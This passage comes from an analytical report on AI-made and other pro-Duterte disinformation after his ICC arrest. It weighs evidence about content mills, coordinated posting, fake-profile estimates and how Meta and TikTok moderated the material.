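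Some of that increase could come from how fact-checkers choose claims to check. They can test only a small part of what circulates, and they tend to pick claims that are popular, harmful and possible to disprove. If editors became more interested in AI, or a new detector let them settle cases they would once have left alone, the AI share of fact checks would grow even if what people posted stayed the same.

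If the mix of false posts stayed the same, the ratio of AI or edited items to other items among fact checks would depend only on how much more likely fact-checkers were to pick the first kind than the second. The table shows how much that preference would have to grow to raise the share of AI or edited items to 32%.

| AI or edited share in the first weeks | Growth in preference needed to reach 32% |
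|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times |
| One in six | 2.4 times |

Fact-checkers could well have become twice as likely to pick AI fakes over 18 months in which the tools improved and the subject drew more attention, but a ninefold change is hard to believe. This change in what they picked could therefore account for the whole rise if the early share was near one in six, but not if it was much lower. In the March 2025 survey, Chua did not count AI-made posts, but her only examples of them were still images, in a list made up mostly of quote cards and misused footage. That is consistent with a low early share of AI in the strict sense, but does not prove it.

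Better detection is only a limited explanation, because when fact-checkers labelled a clip as recycled in March 2025, they had usually found the original, such as the student press conference in Sultan Kudarat that someone had passed off as a prayer rally. Newer detectors would not change those verdicts. Fact-checkers could have missed AI in clips they never examined, or in those they marked as altered without establishing how, but they identified both of the main early formats correctly.

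Fact-check counts are also biased in the other direction, because fact-checkers need a claim to check. PressOne.PH's *Babification tribute art Facebook content mills leverage AI to boost Dutertes* describes pages that mass-produced AI-made videos of Rodrigo and Sara Duterte as cute toddlers. One post from 2 June got 64,000 likes, and an "angry baby" video two days later got 55,700 likes and 9,800 shares. Hardly anyone would mistake these for real footage, so fact-checkers have little to debunk, and the counts can miss such videos entirely. If they multiplied after 2025, AI-made material favouring Duterte grew more than the fact checks indicate.

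These figures count each false claim once, however many people saw it. The quote card with Vice Ganda's invented praise got 1.6 million views in one TikTok post, and several Facebook posts of it had 84,117 shares between them, according to Chua. The James deepfake came from a small Instagram account, while the AI-made schoolboys had more than seven million views. Weighting the claims by audience could therefore raise the AI share in one month and lower it in the next.

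The increase is probably real, since the early fakes were clearly of other kinds and the tools for making video improved greatly afterwards. Its timing is less certain. The statue posts peaked in May 2025 and the schoolboy video appeared that June, which suggests that AI-made material arrived in bursts, starting more than a year before the quarter in which Chua's 32% was recorded.

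## Who spread the material and what platforms did

Content mills, which are pages that mass-produce posts, published some of the most popular AI-made material supporting Duterte. Most investigations of pro-Duterte accounts have studied copied text, fake profiles or recycled clips, so they explain far more about how false stories of the arrest spread than about who made the AI videos.

### Copied text and fake profiles

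On the day of the arrest, Facebook users repeatedly pasted the same short message. It said that the Philippines was not an ICC member, that the court's warrant was void, and that any Filipino police officer who carried it out would be guilty of kidnapping. *Inside the 12-hour Facebook blitz that framed Duterte's ICC arrest as 'kidnapping'* (Chi, 2025) identified at least 200 accounts and pages that posted it, most of them between the arrest that morning and Duterte's flight late that night.

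Chi counted the identical posts by hand. She explained in GIJN's *How a Filipino Reporter Exposed Disinformation Networks Defending an Ex-President* that she searched Facebook for their opening sentences, spent four or five days entering the results in a spreadsheet, and stopped at 200 because the work was taxing. The true number may be much higher. Because she searched for identical posts, her count doesn't measure what share of all posts about the arrest were copies.

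Identical wording proves that people copied the text, but they can do that without being organised. Most of the accounts had years of posts and photos that looked genuine, and some users added "copy paste" or "CTTO" (credit to the owner). Maria Fema Duterte, a congressional candidate in Cebu, had posted the text on 9 March with a Rappler article that she called fake news. Some later users left in her remark about Rappler, and one pasted her remark above a quote card from a different news outlet. The posts look more like the work of people copying one another than of hired operators with a prepared script, though someone may have organised the first ones.

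Most copies drew few reactions. The most successful one, posted by a page with 2,400 followers, got 2,300 shares. Another page, Bagong Pilipinas 2022, added an AI-made image and got 114 shares. Chi mentions no AI-made video.

Cyabra, an Israeli company that sells software for detecting fake accounts, looked at 1,890 profiles discussing the arrest on X. It judged about a third of them fake, according to Reuters' *Fake accounts drove praise of Duterte and now target Philippine election* (2025). The profiles it judged fake posted identical content with the same hashtags at the same times. Cyabra's chief executive called the activity "digital warfare" and said the fake networks had shaped the conversation.

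Judging by Cyabra's own numbers, the effect seems to have been smaller. The fake profiles wrote about 1,300 posts, which drew about 7,000 likes, comments and shares, or roughly five each. Cyabra also estimated that the posts could have had 11.8 million views, about 9,000 per post. Even if all of those views had happened, only about one in 1,700 would have led to a response. The supposed fakes also posted less than the other profiles, averaging about two posts each compared with more than three.

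Cyabra compared its result with a worldwide norm of 7% to 10% fake accounts in heated debates, but its other Philippine figures are a more useful comparison. In the ten weeks before the arrest, it had judged 37% of profiles discussing the midterm elections fake, and about 45% in a sample discussing the Marcos-backed coalition. By these figures, the share of fake profiles among Duterte's defenders on X was not unusual. Either fake profiles are very common in Philippine politics or Cyabra's software flags too many real Filipino users, and Reuters gives no error rate. The company thought a single source was likely but did not trace one. Its reported findings cover accounts and posts, not AI-made video.

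### Rumours of release on TikTok

In October 2025, San Diego and Allauigan's *‘Manifesting’ interim release?* described more than 100 TikTok accounts that had posted hundreds of videos within five days. Many of the videos announced that the court had granted Duterte interim release. The accounts reused old clips of him boarding a plane or walking with a cane, and some creators filmed themselves dancing or crying with joy under a "breaking news" banner. San Diego and Allauigan do not mention any AI-made videos.

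The case for coordination rests mainly on how many accounts made the same claim at once. This is weaker evidence than identical text posted within minutes, because many people can also repeat an ordinary rumour at the same time, and this one had some basis in real events. The presidential palace had said it would respect whatever the court decided, and Duterte's lawyer told the judges this meant the government did not object to his release. The judges refused release on 26 September but did not publish their reasons until 10 October, which left time for speculation. The people who cried on camera were also not using fake identities, whatever their motives.

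In May 2026, San Diego found a similar burst on Facebook and TikTok, with 132 accounts publishing nearly 200 posts in two days. The posts falsely claimed that the UN Human Rights Council had filed a case against the Marcos government. A man had submitted a written statement to the council, and pro-Duterte vloggers presented it as breaking news. Some Facebook users illustrated the claim with AI-made cards. On TikTok, the video people kept resharing showed a real vlogger reading it aloud.

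### The content mills

AI-made video is central to only one of these investigations. In *‘Babification, tribute art’*, Allauigan (2026) examined Facebook pages that published fake tributes to Duterte after his arrest and later focused on his daughter. The data included 77 posts of tribute art and nearly 130 AI-made videos and pictures of the two Dutertes as toddlers.

The audiences were far larger than those for the copied message or the fake profiles. A picture of Duterte "shell art", posted by the page Duterte News Info on 5 May 2025, drew 290,000 likes. That is about 40 times the total response to the fake profiles' posts in Cyabra's sample, though Facebook is much more widely used in the Philippines than X, and some of the likes may be fake. According to Allauigan, the page Eunoia had 1.1 million followers, and AY GRABE, which posted the video of the schoolboys, had 723,000.

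Many of the toddler videos were mild. In January 2026, a page called Kwentong Bubwit showed "Baby Sara" in a bear jacket, untroubled by the threat of impeachment, and got just over a million views. Others were attacks. In one, the baby practises witchcraft on a puppet resembling Marcos, and in another she fires a missile that trails smoke in pink, the opposition's campaign colour. Allauigan compares the approach to Indonesia's 2024 election, in which Prabowo Subianto, a former general with a fearsome reputation, campaigned as a cuddly grandfather figure.

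Duterte News Info and another page, Bagong Pilipinas 2026, often posted identical AI-made images within minutes of each other, which is the best evidence of coordination. One owner probably ran both pages, or two owners shared files and a schedule. The toddler videos and tribute art carried tags such as "Duterte 2028" or green heart emojis, but these are weaker evidence because any supporter might use them. It is therefore less clear that bigger pages such as Eunoia and AY GRABE belonged to the same operation.

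Of 34 posts from Duterte News Info, 31 carried a notice that the content was AI-generated and "for Entertainment purposes only". Allauigan thinks the pages used such wording to avoid fact-checkers and moderators. They may have, but an owner who just wanted to be open about using AI would have written much the same thing.

Whether disclosed AI content deceives people depends on what else the post claims. The toddler videos hardly need a warning, but the tribute art does, because its captions presented it as the work of real people. A viewer who believes the caption and overlooks the notice gets a false idea of how popular Duterte is, as happened with the "Dutch" sculpture. Even correct AI labels on every picture wouldn't show viewers if one person ran several pages that look like separate groups of fans.

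Other large pages attacked the families of drug war victims, mostly with ordinary posts. Rappler's *As Duterte faces ICC, supporters discredit drug war victims* (2026) reports an analysis by The Nerve, a data forensics company, of Facebook posts about the drug war around the February 2026 hearings. About 30% cast doubt on the victims. Two pages, one with a million followers, published identical posts within a minute of each other. Many of the most mocked posts, however, were plain quote cards with neutral captions, and tens of thousands of people reacted to them with a laughing face. The identical posts may have been coordinated, but much of the ridicule could have come from ordinary users.

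### Money, politics and belief

Some of the pages made money. Allauigan used a tracking site to confirm that Facebook was paying two pages that published false tributes, Duterte News Info and Bagong Pilipinas, through its programme for creators, which accepts AI-made images. Kwentong Bubwit sold pillows of the baby politicians and made sponsored videos for a nappy brand. On YouTube, people who posted false stories about the ICC case could earn up to 20,000 a day, presumably in pesos, according to a Rappler calculation cited by PCIJ, though most channels probably earned far less.

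Philippine Facebook pages and accounts were sending readers to websites full of advertisements years before the AI videos appeared. In 2018, Facebook removed 95 such pages and 39 accounts (Facebook, 2018). One page was called Duterte Media, but others in the network covered entertainment.

Paid political work is harder to show. Rappler reported that The Nerve found pro-Duterte advertisements costing from less than ₱100 to ₱8,999 each, which an enthusiastic supporter could afford. By comparison, Senate candidate Camille Villar spent ₱25 million on Facebook advertisements in the three months before the 2025 election, according to the Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines*.

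Regine Cabato, a journalist who covers influence operations, told Chi that some of Duterte's followers had become so committed that they would spread lies and harass people "for free". A sincere supporter may also welcome the advertising income, and a page owner with no political views may praise the Dutertes because their fans click. The content mills switched their focus from Duterte to his daughter after she announced her presidential bid, which could have been campaign work or a commercial decision.

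Matching posts can't show who paid for them, because a campaign office, a volunteers' group chat and a single owner with several pages can all produce them. For *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines*, Reuters reporters obtained a contract for a marketing firm, InfinitUs, to guide public opinion on Facebook and X, along with progress reports written for the Chinese embassy. Allauigan offers no comparable evidence about the content mills.

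AI companies sometimes have such evidence, because they can see what customers type. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes the company's ban on ChatGPT accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a Philippine marketing firm working for the opposite side. The users had ChatGPT analyse posts about Marcos, suggest themes for replies and write large numbers of comments, usually ten words or fewer, praising Marcos or criticising Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that promoted Marcos's agenda, and other comments appeared under news reports on Facebook.

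OpenAI linked the operation to the firm partly because the same users had ChatGPT write sales pitches describing it, but OpenAI did not name a client. Most of the thousands of comments it found had no likes, replies or shares, and none had ten or more. The case involves AI-written text, and OpenAI does not say that the channels' videos were AI-made. It does show that both camps could use hidden promotion.

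DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) describes how a Chinese operation known as Spamouflage used fake profiles to reply to Filipino activists' Facebook posts with comments and AI-made images opposing Marcos and supporting Sara Duterte. DFRLab does not connect the images to her father's arrest.

### What Meta did

The fullest account of a platform's response to the arrest concerns a fake video that nobody has shown to be AI-made. In March 2025 a Facebook user reshared a post with footage of a protest in Serbia, a soundtrack of people chanting "Duterte!" and the caption "Netherland". The original post had about 100,000 views. Another user reported the reshared post, Meta left it up, and the case went to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

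According to the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*, Meta's software flagged the original post as possible misinformation and put it in a queue for fact-checkers. The fact-checkers had too many posts to review and never got to it. Posts drop out of the queue after seven days. Meta temporarily showed the post lower in people's feeds and did nothing else.

Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false. When they rate a video, Meta's software looks for copies and applies the same rating, but only if the copies are nearly identical. The software treated this version as different because it had a patriotic song, "Bayan Ko", in the background. This weakness also matters for AI-made videos, since anyone with a video generator can easily produce new versions.

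Meta can also create a special queue for major events, using keywords to find relevant posts. It did not create one for the arrest, and told the Board it had received no reports of misinformation around the midterm elections that could soon lead to violence or physical harm. Meta has three labels for altered media, but it did not put a warning label on the video. One reason it gave was that the elections were two months away, which left others time to correct the claim. In November 2025 the Board ruled that Meta was right to leave the post up but should have treated the arrest as a critical event, created the queue and applied a warning label.

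| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI Info | AI-made images that Meta detects or that users disclose |
| High-Risk | Realistic altered or generated media that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter |
| High-Risk AI | The same kind of media, with reliable signs that someone used AI |

The High-Risk label triggers a warning when someone tries to share the post, but it does not reduce the post's reach. The Board says "AI Info" is for images only, but VERA Files saw an AI label on the video of the schoolboys, so Meta may apply "AI Info" more broadly.

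Users must tell Meta when they post realistic AI-made video. Disclosure also benefits them, because once a post has one of Meta's AI labels, fact-checkers can't rate it false merely for being AI-made. They can still rate a separate false claim, such as that Dutch artists built a statue. A notice typed into a caption is not a Meta label, so the disclaimers on Duterte News Info would not necessarily have protected its posts in this way.

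The Board asked Meta to explain its labels publicly and to give fact-checkers a separate queue for posts that resemble ones they have already checked. In *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025), Meta classed both recommendations as work it already does. It promised more detailed internal guidance on what counts as a matter of public importance but declined to change the public rules.

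Philippine officials also pressed the platforms. Ten days after the arrest, a House inquiry into online disinformation held its third hearing, and vloggers it had subpoenaed attended for the first time (Flores, 2025, *After Duterte’s ICC arrest, more vloggers show up at House disinfo hearing*). In early May, Meta told the government's technology department that it had removed thousands of fake accounts and pages, some of them run from abroad, according to *Meta takes down ‘thousands’ of fake accounts, pages*. A department official complained of delays. Newsbytes.PH reported that by election day the department was praising Meta for removing some posts within an hour, but the department did not identify the posts.

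San Diego, Allauigan and Balbedina (2025), in *Repetitive, synchronized comments make Duterte-related content most engaged*, found waves of similar comments under the ICC's Facebook posts, including "open letters" with the same structure and phrasing. Even a routine update about Guatemala drew 6,203 comments, nearly six times the usual number. The court later closed its Facebook comment sections, according to PressOne.PH.

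### What TikTok did

In April 2025, TikTok removed three covert networks aimed at Filipinos. According to VERA Files, they had 124, 36 and 29 accounts and praised or attacked politicians, but TikTok's descriptions do not make clear whether any supported Duterte. SCMP's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections* reported that the company also removed more than a million fake or spam accounts before the midterms. TikTok told The Philippine Star in April that it took down 98% of harmful misinformation proactively, but it gave no total for such removals (Clapano, 2025).

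TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-made scenes and people, and it is stricter than Meta in banning some deepfakes even when they are labelled. Its guidelines from August 2025 prohibit deepfakes that show public figures commenting on matters they have not addressed. A realistic fake of an ICC judge calling for Duterte's release would therefore break the rules, while a video of a cartoonish toddler probably would not.

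A case unrelated to the arrest shows how TikTok enforced those rules. Between January and September 2025, an account called Gising Pampanga posted 23 videos attacking politicians, including the former House speaker Martin Romualdez. Nine were deepfakes in which lawmakers seemed to confess to stealing flood control money, and none had an AI label. *Inside the TikTok network boosting ‘confessions’ of flood control corruption* (Chi and Chua) analysed more than 11,000 comments under the videos and found that 57.6% were duplicates or near-duplicates.

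That percentage alone is weak evidence, because real people also post "tama" ("correct") or three crocodile emojis under videos about corruption. The timing is more suspicious, because hundreds of comments arrived in tight bursts under four of the videos. At least 370 of the accounts that posted them had usernames made up of "user" and a string of digits. Such comments can lead TikTok's software to recommend a video to more people.

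Gising Pampanga's TikTok account was gone by 5 November, shortly after Philstar.com asked TikTok about it, and the company confirmed a permanent ban. TikTok also said that, of the AI-made content it removed for breaking its rules from April to June, it had found 97% before any user reported it. That figure excludes content TikTok failed to remove, which at the time included Gising Pampanga's videos.

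Neither Meta nor TikTok appears to have announced the removal of a network for spreading AI-made videos supporting Duterte. Meta mentioned thousands of accounts and pages to the Philippine government but did not name them, so they could include such a network. Facebook was more specific in March 2019, when it announced that it had removed 200 Philippine pages, groups and accounts for using fake identities and coordinating with one another (Gleicher, 2019, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From the Philippines*). It linked them to a network organised by Nic Gabunada, who said he had managed Duterte's online campaign in 2016, according to Reuters' *Facebook removes online network over ‘inauthentic behaviour’*.
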